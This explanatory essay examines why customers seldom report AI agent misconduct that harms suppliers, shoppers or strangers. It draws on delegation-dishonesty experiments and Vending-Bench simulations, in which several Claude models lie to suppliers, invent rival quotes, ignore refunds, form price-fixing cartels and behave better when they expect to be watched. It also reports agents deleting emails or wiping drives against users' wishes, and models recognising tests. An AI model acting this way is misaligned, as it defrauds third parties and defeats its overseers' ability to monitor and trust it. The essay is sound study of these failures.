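# Agent misbehavior that customers have no incentive to report

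## What a paying customer checks and what escapes the check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying, sending emails or running code, usually with little supervision. Some agent misbehavior hurts the customer the agent works for, who then has good reason to complain. Other misbehavior harms a supplier, a website or a stranger but leaves the customer unharmed or even better off, so the customer has little incentive to report it.

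Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an everyday task of the kind firms now give to agents. A mid-sized manufacturer authorizes an agent to reorder consumables when stock runs low, up to 50,000 rupees an order. The agent reads the inventory, compares vendors' quotes and places the order. The manufacturer is the customer, meaning the person or firm that an agent works for and that accepts or rejects its work, whether or not it pays a fee. The developer is the company that trains the model behind the agent or supplies it as a service. Anyone else the agent's acts affect is a third party. A vendor that the agent deals with directly is a counterparty, and whoever runs a website that the agent visits is a site operator. The order also affects people who never dealt with the agent. A rival vendor loses a sale, and a defective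 part may endanger the workers who use it. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

Three devices regulate much of the traffic between agents and websites. Terms of service are a site's contract with its users, and they may forbid automated access. A robots.txt file lists which automated visitors may read which pages, and obeying it is voluntary. A user-agent string is the label that software sends to a website to identify itself, and whoever writes the software chooses it. A customer who orders toner normally sees none of the three. A court has had to rule on who is visiting a shop's site when a customer's agent goes there.

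### The case for relying on customers

Customer review means the checking customers do before accepting an agent's work, and the complaints they make afterward. It is appealing as a safety check because it is almost free. Customers read the work, they have money at stake, and a developer that ignores their complaints loses their business. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, a charge any buyer would notice on the bill. They add that a bank can often reverse a purchase when the buyer believes the agent exceeded its authority.

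Complaints can also change products. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how a public complaint forced the software company Replit to update its coding agent. The researchers extracted 698 separate incidents from about 3.4 million posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. In each, an AI system appeared to act against the intentions of the people in charge of it or to hide what it was doing. Most of the incidents they describe in detail hurt the user. One agent cleared hundreds of emails out of an inbox while its user told it to stop, and another wiped a drive that held years of photographs. The highest-scoring incident harmed an outsider, a software maintainer, who documented it himself before the agent's owner came forward. The method favors harm to users because the researchers searched for screenshots and shared conversations,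 which the user is normally the one to have.

Customer review is best placed to catch the kind of damage that Zhang and Jiang (2026) define in *Owner-Harm*. An agent harms its owner when its actions leave the owner worse off, for example by leaking passwords, deleting files or making commitments without permission. They criticize safety tests for neglecting this harm and concentrating on crimes against others, typically ones in which a malicious user directs the agent against a victim. Neither category covers cases where an honest customer's agent cheats a supplier without being asked to.

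### When a customer speaks up

To flag an act is to reject it or to report it to someone who can stop it from recurring. A simple rule captures the customer's incentives. A customer who sees an act flags it when

L + aH − G > c

where L is the customer's own loss from the act, G is the customer's gain, H is the harm to others, and c is the cost of flagging, including any legal exposure. The weight a expresses how much the customer cares about that harm. It is 0 for a customer who is indifferent to others and 1 for a customer who counts a stranger's dollar as equal to its own. All the figures below are illustrative.

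| What the agent does | L | G | H | c | The customer flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the wrong toner | $60 | $0 | $0 | $20 | always |
| Wins a discount by lying to a supplier | $0 | $400 | $400 | $20 | if a exceeds 1.05 |
| Overloads the supplier's website | $0 | $0 | $400 | $20 | if a exceeds 0.05 |
| Tells the same lie, and reporting it would cost the customer a further $5,000 in legal claims | $0 | $400 | $400 | $5,020 | if a exceeds 13.55 |
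| Tells the same lie, with a 1 in 10 chance that the supplier finds out and ends a contract worth $5,000 | $500 | $400 | $400 | $20 | always |

The customer would report the wrong order, because 60 is more than 20. For the discount, the condition is 400a − 400 > 20, which gives a > 1.05. Whenever the customer loses nothing by the act and gains exactly what somebody else loses, the threshold is 1 + c/G, which is always above 1. So the customer would report the act only if it valued the supplier's money more than its own. The rule is crude because it puts a monetary value on conscience. Some people would refuse a discount won by a lie, whatever its size, and others would never ask how they got it.

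### Four reasons for silence

Customers often do not see the act, although the rule assumes they do. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models across seven games, including a car sale and a contract for an engineer's services. In some runs, a second model played a user on one side who could brief the agent, answer its questions and approve or refuse the final deal, but could not read the messages between the two agents. With a user present, misbehavior toward the other side roughly doubled compared with the same games under written instructions alone. In one run, an agent threatened to turn to other buyers when the game contained none. The count also includes some plain errors, such as agents misstating where the talks stood. The increase persisted even when the user sent only a stock neutral message,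 so it did not depend on the user asking for misbehavior. Misbehavior also did not correlate with payout, so a user cannot tell from the deal how the agent got it.

Darapaneni and colleagues attribute what customers miss to what economists call hidden action, in which the customer sees the results but not the steps behind them. In their ordering example, text on a vendor's web page steers the agent away from a rival, and the agent places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The customer takes weeks to find out, even though it is losing its own money. Kolt (2026) makes a related point in *Governing AI Agents* about an agent that runs an online business, where profit is easy to measure but whether the agent avoids dubious practices is much harder to measure.

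Checking also costs money, so the customer must decide how much to do. Darapaneni and colleagues model this choice by weighing the cost of reviewing an act against the expected harm of letting it through, with an allowance for errors that spread. When the expected harm is about a third of the cost of review, the cheapest course is to check about a fifth of the agent's acts. When it is four fifths, the cheapest course is to check more than nine in ten. If the full harm is four fifths of the cost of review, but the customer bears only harm equal to about a third of that cost and others bear the rest, the customer will check about a fifth of the acts, even though accounting for everyone's losses would justify checking nearly all of them. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than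 its size.

A customer may also see the act and not care. For example, a customer may read in the log that a supplier's site slowed down and scroll past. In the rule, the loss is then zero and the weight is close to zero. *Delegation Rights* (2026) reaches the same result formally. In its model, giving users control over their agents encourages investment in useful agents, but the private payoff includes only a fraction of the benefit from reducing risk. Without liability, compensating payments or certification, the incentive to protect third parties generally stays too weak.

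Customers have more reason to stay silent when they gain from the misbehavior than when they are indifferent to it. To report the lie to the supplier, a customer who got the discount would have to give up $400 as well as go to some trouble for a stranger. In the table, the overloaded website and the first lie both do $400 of harm, cause the customer no loss and cost $20 to flag, but the threshold is 0.05 for the website and 1.05 for the lie. Models running simulated shops have lied to their suppliers.

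The customer may also incriminate itself by reporting. A complaint that "your agent lied to my supplier" is a written admission that the customer holds money obtained by a lie. Even a report that admits no wrongdoing can expose business secrets. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give confidentiality as one reason professional developers may be unable or unwilling to post what their agents did.

### What pulls the other way

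Conscience raises a, while reputation works through L. The last row of the table shows that even a modest chance of losing a good supplier can outweigh the discount, in which case a customer with no conscience flags the lie. Liability can work either way. It adds to the expected loss if the customer would have to answer for the lie anyway, but it adds to the cost of flagging if the report would expose the lie. The second effect is strongest for a customer who otherwise expects never to be found out.

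A customer also has a selfish reason to mind an agent that cheats others, since it may cheat the customer too. Pan and colleagues found some support for this worry. In 14.3 percent of games with a user, the agents also misbehaved toward that user, for instance by misreporting the other side's offer or claiming to have sent a counteroffer that they never sent. This average doesn't show whether an agent that bluffs a seller is the one that will mislead its customer, but it is a fair reason to read the log.

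The law has long tried to deter harm that conscience does not prevent. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law, which governs people who act for others, deals with three parties: the principal who assigns the task, the agent who carries it out, and the third party the agent deals with. If principals could keep the profits of a deal and disown the harm, third parties would stop dealing with agents. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have mostly modeled only the agent and its user or programmer. The legal remedy also depends on attribution, which means linking an act that a third party sees to the account or customer behind the agent. Without that link, an injured third party has nobody to sue, and the customer's expected loss falls back toward zero.

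### Safety problem or commercial dispute

A supplier who loses $400 to an agent's bluff has a commercial grievance, and buyers bluffed suppliers long before agents existed. The bluff matters for safety if it reveals a tendency that would be dangerous in the same model with a different customer or more access. Such tendencies include deceiving people to reach a goal, breaking through a barrier, and concealing what was done, but not bargaining hard and honestly. A dispute over whether a shop may turn away a rival's shopping agent is mainly about money, though it starts to matter for safety if the agent disguises itself to get in.

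Researchers disagree about whether an agent that helps its user do wrong is misaligned. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on alignment failures, in which a model does not act on the values its makers intended. One of its four examples, all from simulations, is agents that help users commit fraud. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measure misalignment against the intentions of the user, the deploying firm or the developer, and in their scoring guide they rank misuse driven by the user as noise. Anthropic would therefore count an agent that helps a willing customer defraud a supplier as a safety failure, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues would score it very low. An agent that lies without being asked is even harder to classify, because its customer is content but its developer may have forbidden the lie.

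Kolt considers it too narrow to align an agent with one person's goals, because this leaves out externalities. His examples are an agent that discriminates unfairly on price and one that buys goods with an egregious environmental impact. Riedl and Desai favor the customer more. They would train agents to be loyal to the customer except where an act breaks the law, and to be honest about whom they represent. Such agents could still do a good deal of lawful harm on the customer's behalf.

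Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that the two categories in her title can be kept apart. She imagines Bob, who buys an AI strategist that will rescue his business, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few centuries. The bad outcome requires both Bob's choice and the system's odd values, and it may also be an oversight by lawmakers. The supplier's loss of $400 is a smaller case of the same kind, because the model produced the lie and the customer kept the discount. It seems more useful to record both contributions than to argue over which defines the case.

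### Five questions for any case

Five questions separate what customer review can catch from what it misses:

1. What did the agent do?
2. What did its customer gain?
3. What could the customer see?
4. Who noticed, and whom did they tell?
5. What followed?

The fourth matters because the person who notices often has nowhere to complain. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30. Only one clearly described a way for an affected person to challenge an act, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a running agent. The systems may have complaint routes that the documents leave out, but a stranger has only public information to find them with, and the customer who could look further doesn't need the remedy.

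*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to an outside data service and slows it down for everyone else. The agent's customer gets fresh prices and may see only a price list. The service's operator notices the traffic but cannot alert the customer because it cannot identify the account behind the queries. Only the operator is then in a position to respond. If it blocks the queries, the customer's first complaint will probably be that the prices have stopped updating.

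## Experiments on people who profit when an AI cheats for them

The flagging rule predicts that customers will rarely complain about an act they profit from. Experimenters can test this by giving people a chance to earn small sums from a machine's dishonesty. The most detailed evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with participants in the United States.

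### The die-roll task

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result, and earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Behavioral scientists use the task widely, and cheating in it predicts behavior outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport.

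In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some gave it explicit rules, stating which number to report for each possible roll. Others picked one of three sets of past reports for it to learn from: one accurate, one sometimes inflated, and one all sixes. The rest set a broad goal on a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The machine converted the dial setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed rolls at random until they added up to it. A second study, of 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those who could use a machine did so.

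| How participants reported | Participants in study 1 | Participants in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 | 205 | about 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Machine, training examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Machine, broad goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The figures for machines in study 2 cover only the people who chose to delegate.

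The 15 percent in the last row shows how few people insisted on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the other 85 percent wanted a fraud. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have looked honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the observed share. Anyone who set the dial one notch away from accuracy also counted as a partial cheater. Slight nudges cannot explain the whole result, though, because Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far the reported numbers rose. The pattern also held when the dial had different labels.

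### Profit without asking for a lie

People forgo profitable lies partly because they do not want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Under explicit rules, a participant who wants the extra money has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a 6 when the die shows a 2. With the dial, the participant asks only for profit and leaves the machine to work out which numbers to falsify. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. A customer who tells an agent to get the best price out of a supplier gives a similar instruction.

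However, most commercial agents take instructions in ordinary language, and participants asked for much less cheating when they gave instructions that way. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. The writers said they had wanted some cheating in 25 percent of the instructions, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40 percent asked for cheating, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some instructions only hinted at it. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

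It is unclear whether the 25 percent or the 85 percent better indicates how customers would behave. The people who wrote instructions had to say how the agent should report the rolls, which made the question of honesty explicit. A customer looking for cheap toner may never think about honesty, and in that respect is more like the people who used the dial.

People may feel less guilty about an act when an AI carries it out, even if the AI decides nothing. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked people to divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this made the session much longer. About 35 percent did, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Some may have decided on a small gift first and then used ChatGPT as an excuse. But people who cared more about others were more likely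 to use it, so selfish people choosing ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the smaller gifts.

### Machines obeyed more often than people

Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions. These human agents earned five cents for each report that matched what the instructions' author had intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money. They still complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, across the die-roll task and a later tax task. The language models complied with about 95 percent of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time.

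The tax task is closer to the problem of harm to third parties because cheating took money from a charity rather than from the researchers, as in the die-roll task. The 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35 percent tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, so every dollar they hid cost the charity 35 cents. On average, they wanted a machine agent to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent. The gap is statistically significant but small, and the charity would have received most of the tax owed if the agents had done what participants intended.

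The researchers also tested three messages meant to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a statement that the specific misreporting was dishonest, and an outright prohibition of it. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's instructions. The prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best, cutting the odds of compliance by more than 99 percent in the die-roll task and by 94 percent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, refused most requests under every message, but the other three still complied with most requests unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. This remedy is awkward because somebody has to write a new prohibition for each kind of task, and a customer who wants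 the money has no reason to add one.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates say little about current ones.

### Reviewing work that is already done

In the main studies, participants chose their instructions before the machine acted. A customer reviewing finished work instead learns of a lie that has already happened and that they never asked for. The customer might find the money easier to keep because someone else did the lying, or harder to keep because they can no longer pretend not to know. The die-roll and tax studies cannot settle this because participants had no chance to veto or report what the machine had done.

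In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw a series of past die-roll reports from several agents and chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, earlier finding among humans by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. People who had money to divide tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. If customers choose agents by results, they could reward misconduct in the very reviews that are supposed to catch it.

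No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the veto directly, by showing people a finished act that earned them money at a stranger's expense and letting them accept, refuse or report it. In the negotiations by Pan and colleagues, a model played the user. Researchers could run a direct test by paying participants the proceeds of an agent's negotiation, showing them the transcript with the lie in it, and varying both the gain and the cost of objecting. The results would give a first estimate of how much customers care about a supplier's loss.

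The nearest substitute is an experiment on professionals advised by an AI. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant solved, and the bankers' pay on how much a chosen borrower paid back. One group received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, strongly favoring men and somewhat favoring Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate. Another group received advice from a model that ignored both characteristics, and a third received no advice.

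The professionals followed the two models equally often, in 55 percent of cases, according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference abstract. Each choice had two options, so random choices would have matched the advice about half the time. The professionals therefore relied on the AI only a little, and the warning did not reduce that reliance. When 13 of the participants later took part in interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness wherever the two conflicted. That supports the premise about customers, though recommending an applicant is very different from lying to a supplier.

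In other experiments, people let an agent's unrequested actions through even though they had no profit to gain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including spending money, sending information and reading private data. Users who approved or refused each action individually let about 40 percent of the seven through. When users first wrote standing rules to allow an action, forbid it or have the agent ask, about 60 percent went through. Most users had chosen "ask" and then said yes, personally approving 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers also reviewed an agent's proposed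 actions, with no pay at stake when they refused one.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. The teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI rather than another teacher. Accepting the grade harmed the student without benefiting the teacher, so reviewers can miss harm to others even when they have no financial motive. It remains unclear how much more they would let pass if they profited from it.

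### People who stayed honest

Many participants turned down the money they could have made by cheating. About three quarters of those who wrote explicit rules wrote honest ones, and half of those who chose training examples chose the accurate set. In the natural-language studies, after participants had tried both doing the task and delegating it, 74 percent said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Honest participants felt this most strongly. Some of the others may have found the task too trivial to delegate.

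*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that observers may judge people more leniently for a bad outcome if they delegated the task to a machine rather than a human. The delegators did not take advantage of this. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. But contributing in that game also protects the contributor, whereas a customer can often deceive a supplier and lose nothing.

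*When Bots Do the Negotiating* (USC Viterbi, 2020) summarizes three experiments by Mell, Mozgai, Gratch and Lucas in which people were willing to use deceptive techniques if they had more negotiating experience or had just had a bad experience negotiating. Ten minutes of bad experience could be enough. In some of the experiments, participants programmed agents to negotiate for them. A buyer who feels cheated by suppliers may therefore be a poor judge of an agent that cheats those suppliers.

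The best evidence that people object to selfish agents comes from studying what people consider appropriate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In one of their two experiments, 1,153 people rated 11 ways of splitting £10 between two players and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. They rated the offers less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a human did, although the most common ratings did not change. In the other, people found it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

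The person rejecting the offer in that experiment was the recipient, who in a commercial deal would be the counterparty. The raters had no share in the split either, so they lost nothing by disapproving. Their reactions don't show whether a customer whom the agent had enriched would also object, and no experiment appears to have shown users turning down a profitable lie that an agent had already told for them.

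## Simulated shop managers that lied to suppliers and fixed prices

The experiments on people do not show what kind of work an agent would present to its customer for approval. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long tasks, has collected many examples by having models manage simulated vending machines. In these tests, the agent's customer is the business owner, while shoppers, suppliers and rivals are third parties.

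### A score that counts only money

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers, pays daily fees and deals with disruptions. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. It starts with $500, according to Futurism, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance.

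An owner who looks only at the balance therefore has the same information as the scorer. Refunding a shopper lowers the score, and getting a discount from a supplier raises it, whether or not the agent lied to get the discount.

In a multi-player version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Shoppers almost always pick the cheapest option, so the models face constant pressure to lower their prices. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes Arena instructions telling one Anthropic model that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year.

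### How Claude Opus 5 earned a record balance

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, set a record with a mean final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged just over $8,000. The record probably comes from the single-player test, which ranks models by mean final balance, although TechRepublic presents it as a result of competition between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in the Arena, so Opus 5 is unlikely to have set its record there.

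Opus 5 paid shoppers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference was about $108 a run, or roughly 1 percent of a balance of $11,182. This only roughly estimates what Opus 5 saved, because the two models may have received different numbers of valid complaints. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and processing. Ignored shoppers know about the problem at once, but the owner sees only a slightly higher balance.

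Lying to suppliers can save more than withholding refunds. Opus 5 and Opus 4.6 both invented rival quotes when negotiating. According to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 also told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. The lie won a 40 percent price cut. On an order that would have cost $500, that saves $200, nearly twice what Opus 5 seems to have saved per run by withholding refunds.

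Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rival agents across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This count is harder to interpret than the refunds, because an agent that keeps its truces can look more trustworthy while doing more harm to the public. If a truce was a promise not to undercut each other, breaking it deceived the rival but probably lowered prices for shoppers.

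Agents could complain to a simulated management, but according to TechRepublic, every message drew the same automatic reply, which promised no action, and nobody intervened. Andon Labs found the misconduct because it examined the agents' messages and reasoning. An owner could do the same, but a year's operation produces many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while checking the balance takes a second.

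### Cartels between vending machines

Price-fixing is an agreement between competitors to keep prices higher than competition would allow. In the United States it is a crime under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 justified joining such an agreement in a simulation. The simulation included a tool for reporting unfair behavior, and Opus considered whether another agent might report price coordination as collusion. It concluded that the rules did not forbid tacit coordination, agreed to the deal and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened to start a price war with agents that charged less than the agreed price.

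If a can costs the shop $1 and sells for $1.50, a 34 percent price increase, to $2.01, roughly doubles the owner's profit on each can, from 50 cents to $1.01. The owner might well credit the agent with good pricing.

However, each owner keeps only part of what a cartel takes from shoppers, because the other shops profit as well. Suppose three shops each gain $100, shoppers lose $300, and reporting the cartel costs an owner $20 in trouble. By the flagging rule, an owner would report it if they valued a shopper's dollar at more than 40 cents of their own money. The threshold for the supplier's discount was $1.05, so an owner's conscience is more likely to stop a cartel than to stop a profitable lie. Legal exposure can cancel that advantage. If reporting cost the owner a further $5,000 in legal claims, the threshold would rise to just over $17.

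In June 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed cartels, and that Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals while GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are few, the company ran 24 more in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is still weak evidence of a difference, because if the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

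Part of the gap may arise because Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to strike a deal. But volume does not explain all of it, because coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails.

Ignorance of the law doesn't explain this behavior either. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement to a struggling rival and noted that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, then proposed that rivals divide up products or set minimum prices.

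A rival that joins a cartel shares the profits, so it has as little reason to report the deal as the owner does. Shoppers have a reason to report it but never see the emails. The only others who could report it are rivals that turn the offer down, as GPT-5.5 did.

The prospect of a report may still deter some collusion. Opus 4.8 refused one deal because it seemed risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs judges that when this model behaved well, it did so more out of fear of bad consequences than on ethical grounds. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. If Andon Labs is right, whether a model like Opus 4.8 behaves well depends on whether it expects to be watched, and an owner who checks only the balance gives it little reason to expect that.

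### Whether misconduct paid

Cheating has not consistently raised agents' balances so far, so owners who choose agents by their results will not necessarily end up with ones that cheat.

| Model | Conduct | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Led the single-player test in June 2026; lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices; no lies to suppliers found | Far below Opus 4.7 alone; lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
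| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, proposed cartels | Below Opus 4.7 alone; finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Never joined a cartel | Finished ahead of all three Claude models above in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, colluded, withheld refunds | Record balance of $11,182; lost to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena |

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced Coke well above its rivals' prices and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. Andon Labs suspects that the model reasoned so long that it kept running out of working memory and had to replace its history with summaries. With less reasoning it earned much more, though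 still less than Opus 4.7.

Negotiation is the only weakness of Opus 4.8 that its honesty might explain. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 also lied to suppliers, so some of that advantage may have come from the lies and some from skill, but nobody has separated the two effects.

Part of the evidence that GPT-5.5 won honestly comes from its maker, OpenAI, which has a stake in the result. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited Andon Labs' results and credited the model with beating Opus 4.7 by clean tactics. Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude, which supports his claim about cartels but doesn't establish that the model told suppliers the truth in every negotiation.

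Fable 5 misbehaved and did badly, while GPT-5.5 avoided collusion and did well. A lie still makes an agent richer if it gets a supplier to cut its price by 40 percent, but comparisons between models mix up the profit from misconduct with skill at running a shop. A better test would run the same model in the same simulation many times, with a rule against deceiving suppliers in half of the runs. The difference in average balance between the two halves would estimate how much an owner gives up by insisting on honesty.

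As in the simulated negotiations by Pan and colleagues, the final figure gives the owner no hint of how the agent earned it.

### The models often knew it was a simulation

No real supplier or shopper lost anything in these runs, and the models' reasoning often reflected this. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that treats Vending-Bench as a game may behave better in a real shop, just as a person who bluffs in a board game may be honest in business. The instruction to do whatever it takes makes this reading more plausible, since an agent might take it as permission to act ruthlessly.

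This is a serious objection, and it rules out treating the cartel rates as forecasts. But it would fully excuse the behavior only if models could reliably tell when the stakes are real. An agent that mistook a real supplier for a simulated one could lie to it, and there is some evidence that models sometimes suspect a test where there is none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, its published safety assessment of the model, reports that researchers translated the model's internal activity into short phrases. They found signs that the model was thinking about a grader while it audited expenses, although its instructions mentioned no grading. They found similar signs when it broke a rule about how to fetch web pages during internal use at Anthropic. The translations are imperfect, and many of them came from an early version of the model.

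A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would at work, because it expects examiners to penalize dishonesty. The UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 5 to tell records of real use from synthetic reproductions, shown in pairs, and it identified the real one 95 percent of the time. Simulations may therefore overstate misconduct when they resemble a profit game, but understate it when they are obviously testing ethics.

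Awareness of the simulation also doesn't explain why models in the same Arena behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 had the same chance to profit from imaginary shoppers but refused every cartel. Unless only GPT-5.5 believed the simulation was real, the models must have behaved differently because of their dispositions or training.

### The fraud that Fable 5 refused

Fable 5 lied to a supplier and colluded with rivals, but it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company found this odd because some of the acts the model refused seemed more benign than those it committed. It speculated that the model's limits might depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it would do. Tacit collusion and mild deception are harder to detect than outright fraud.

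This is a guess from one evaluation, and Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into it. A simpler explanation is that the model learned in training to refuse anything called fraud, but saw bluffing in so many accounts of business that it came to treat bluffing as normal. The guess also doesn't specify who would detect the misconduct. Anyone who reads the emails can easily spot a cartel proposal, and a shopper notices a missing refund immediately. Researchers could test the guess by giving a model the same opportunity to cheat several times, varying only the chance of discovery.

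If the guess is correct, customer review would be less effective, because misconduct would be most common where owners are least likely to look.

### Why Anthropic measured so little deception

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it called the model its most aligned to date, with the lowest rate of deceptive behavior in its automated safety audit, The Next Web reported. Yet Andon Labs caught the model inventing supplier quotes. Both findings can be true because they mostly concern different victims.

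In the audit, one model probes Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions and another scores its behavior on several dozen measures. Anthropic defines "user deception" as unprompted, intentional deception of human users. Related measures cover flattery, false claims to have finished a task and failure to admit sloppy work. A customer would have reason to complain about any of these. A separate measure covers willingly helping a human commit fraud. Neither the user deception measure nor the fraud measure clearly covers an agent that bluffs a supplier without being told to.

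Such a lie could raise the broader scores for misaligned behavior, but those scores are averaged over all sessions, so misconduct confined to a few kinds of scenario would barely change them. The audit also tested few multi-agent situations. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the assessment, and the review recommended acknowledging this limited coverage. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include multi-agent situations in future.

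In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the phrase "most aligned model." He thinks Anthropic has shown only that the model scores highest on the company's automated tests, though he accepts that the things those tests check for have improved in practice. The vending results support both points, since a model can become more honest with its users while it continues to deceive the people those users trade with.

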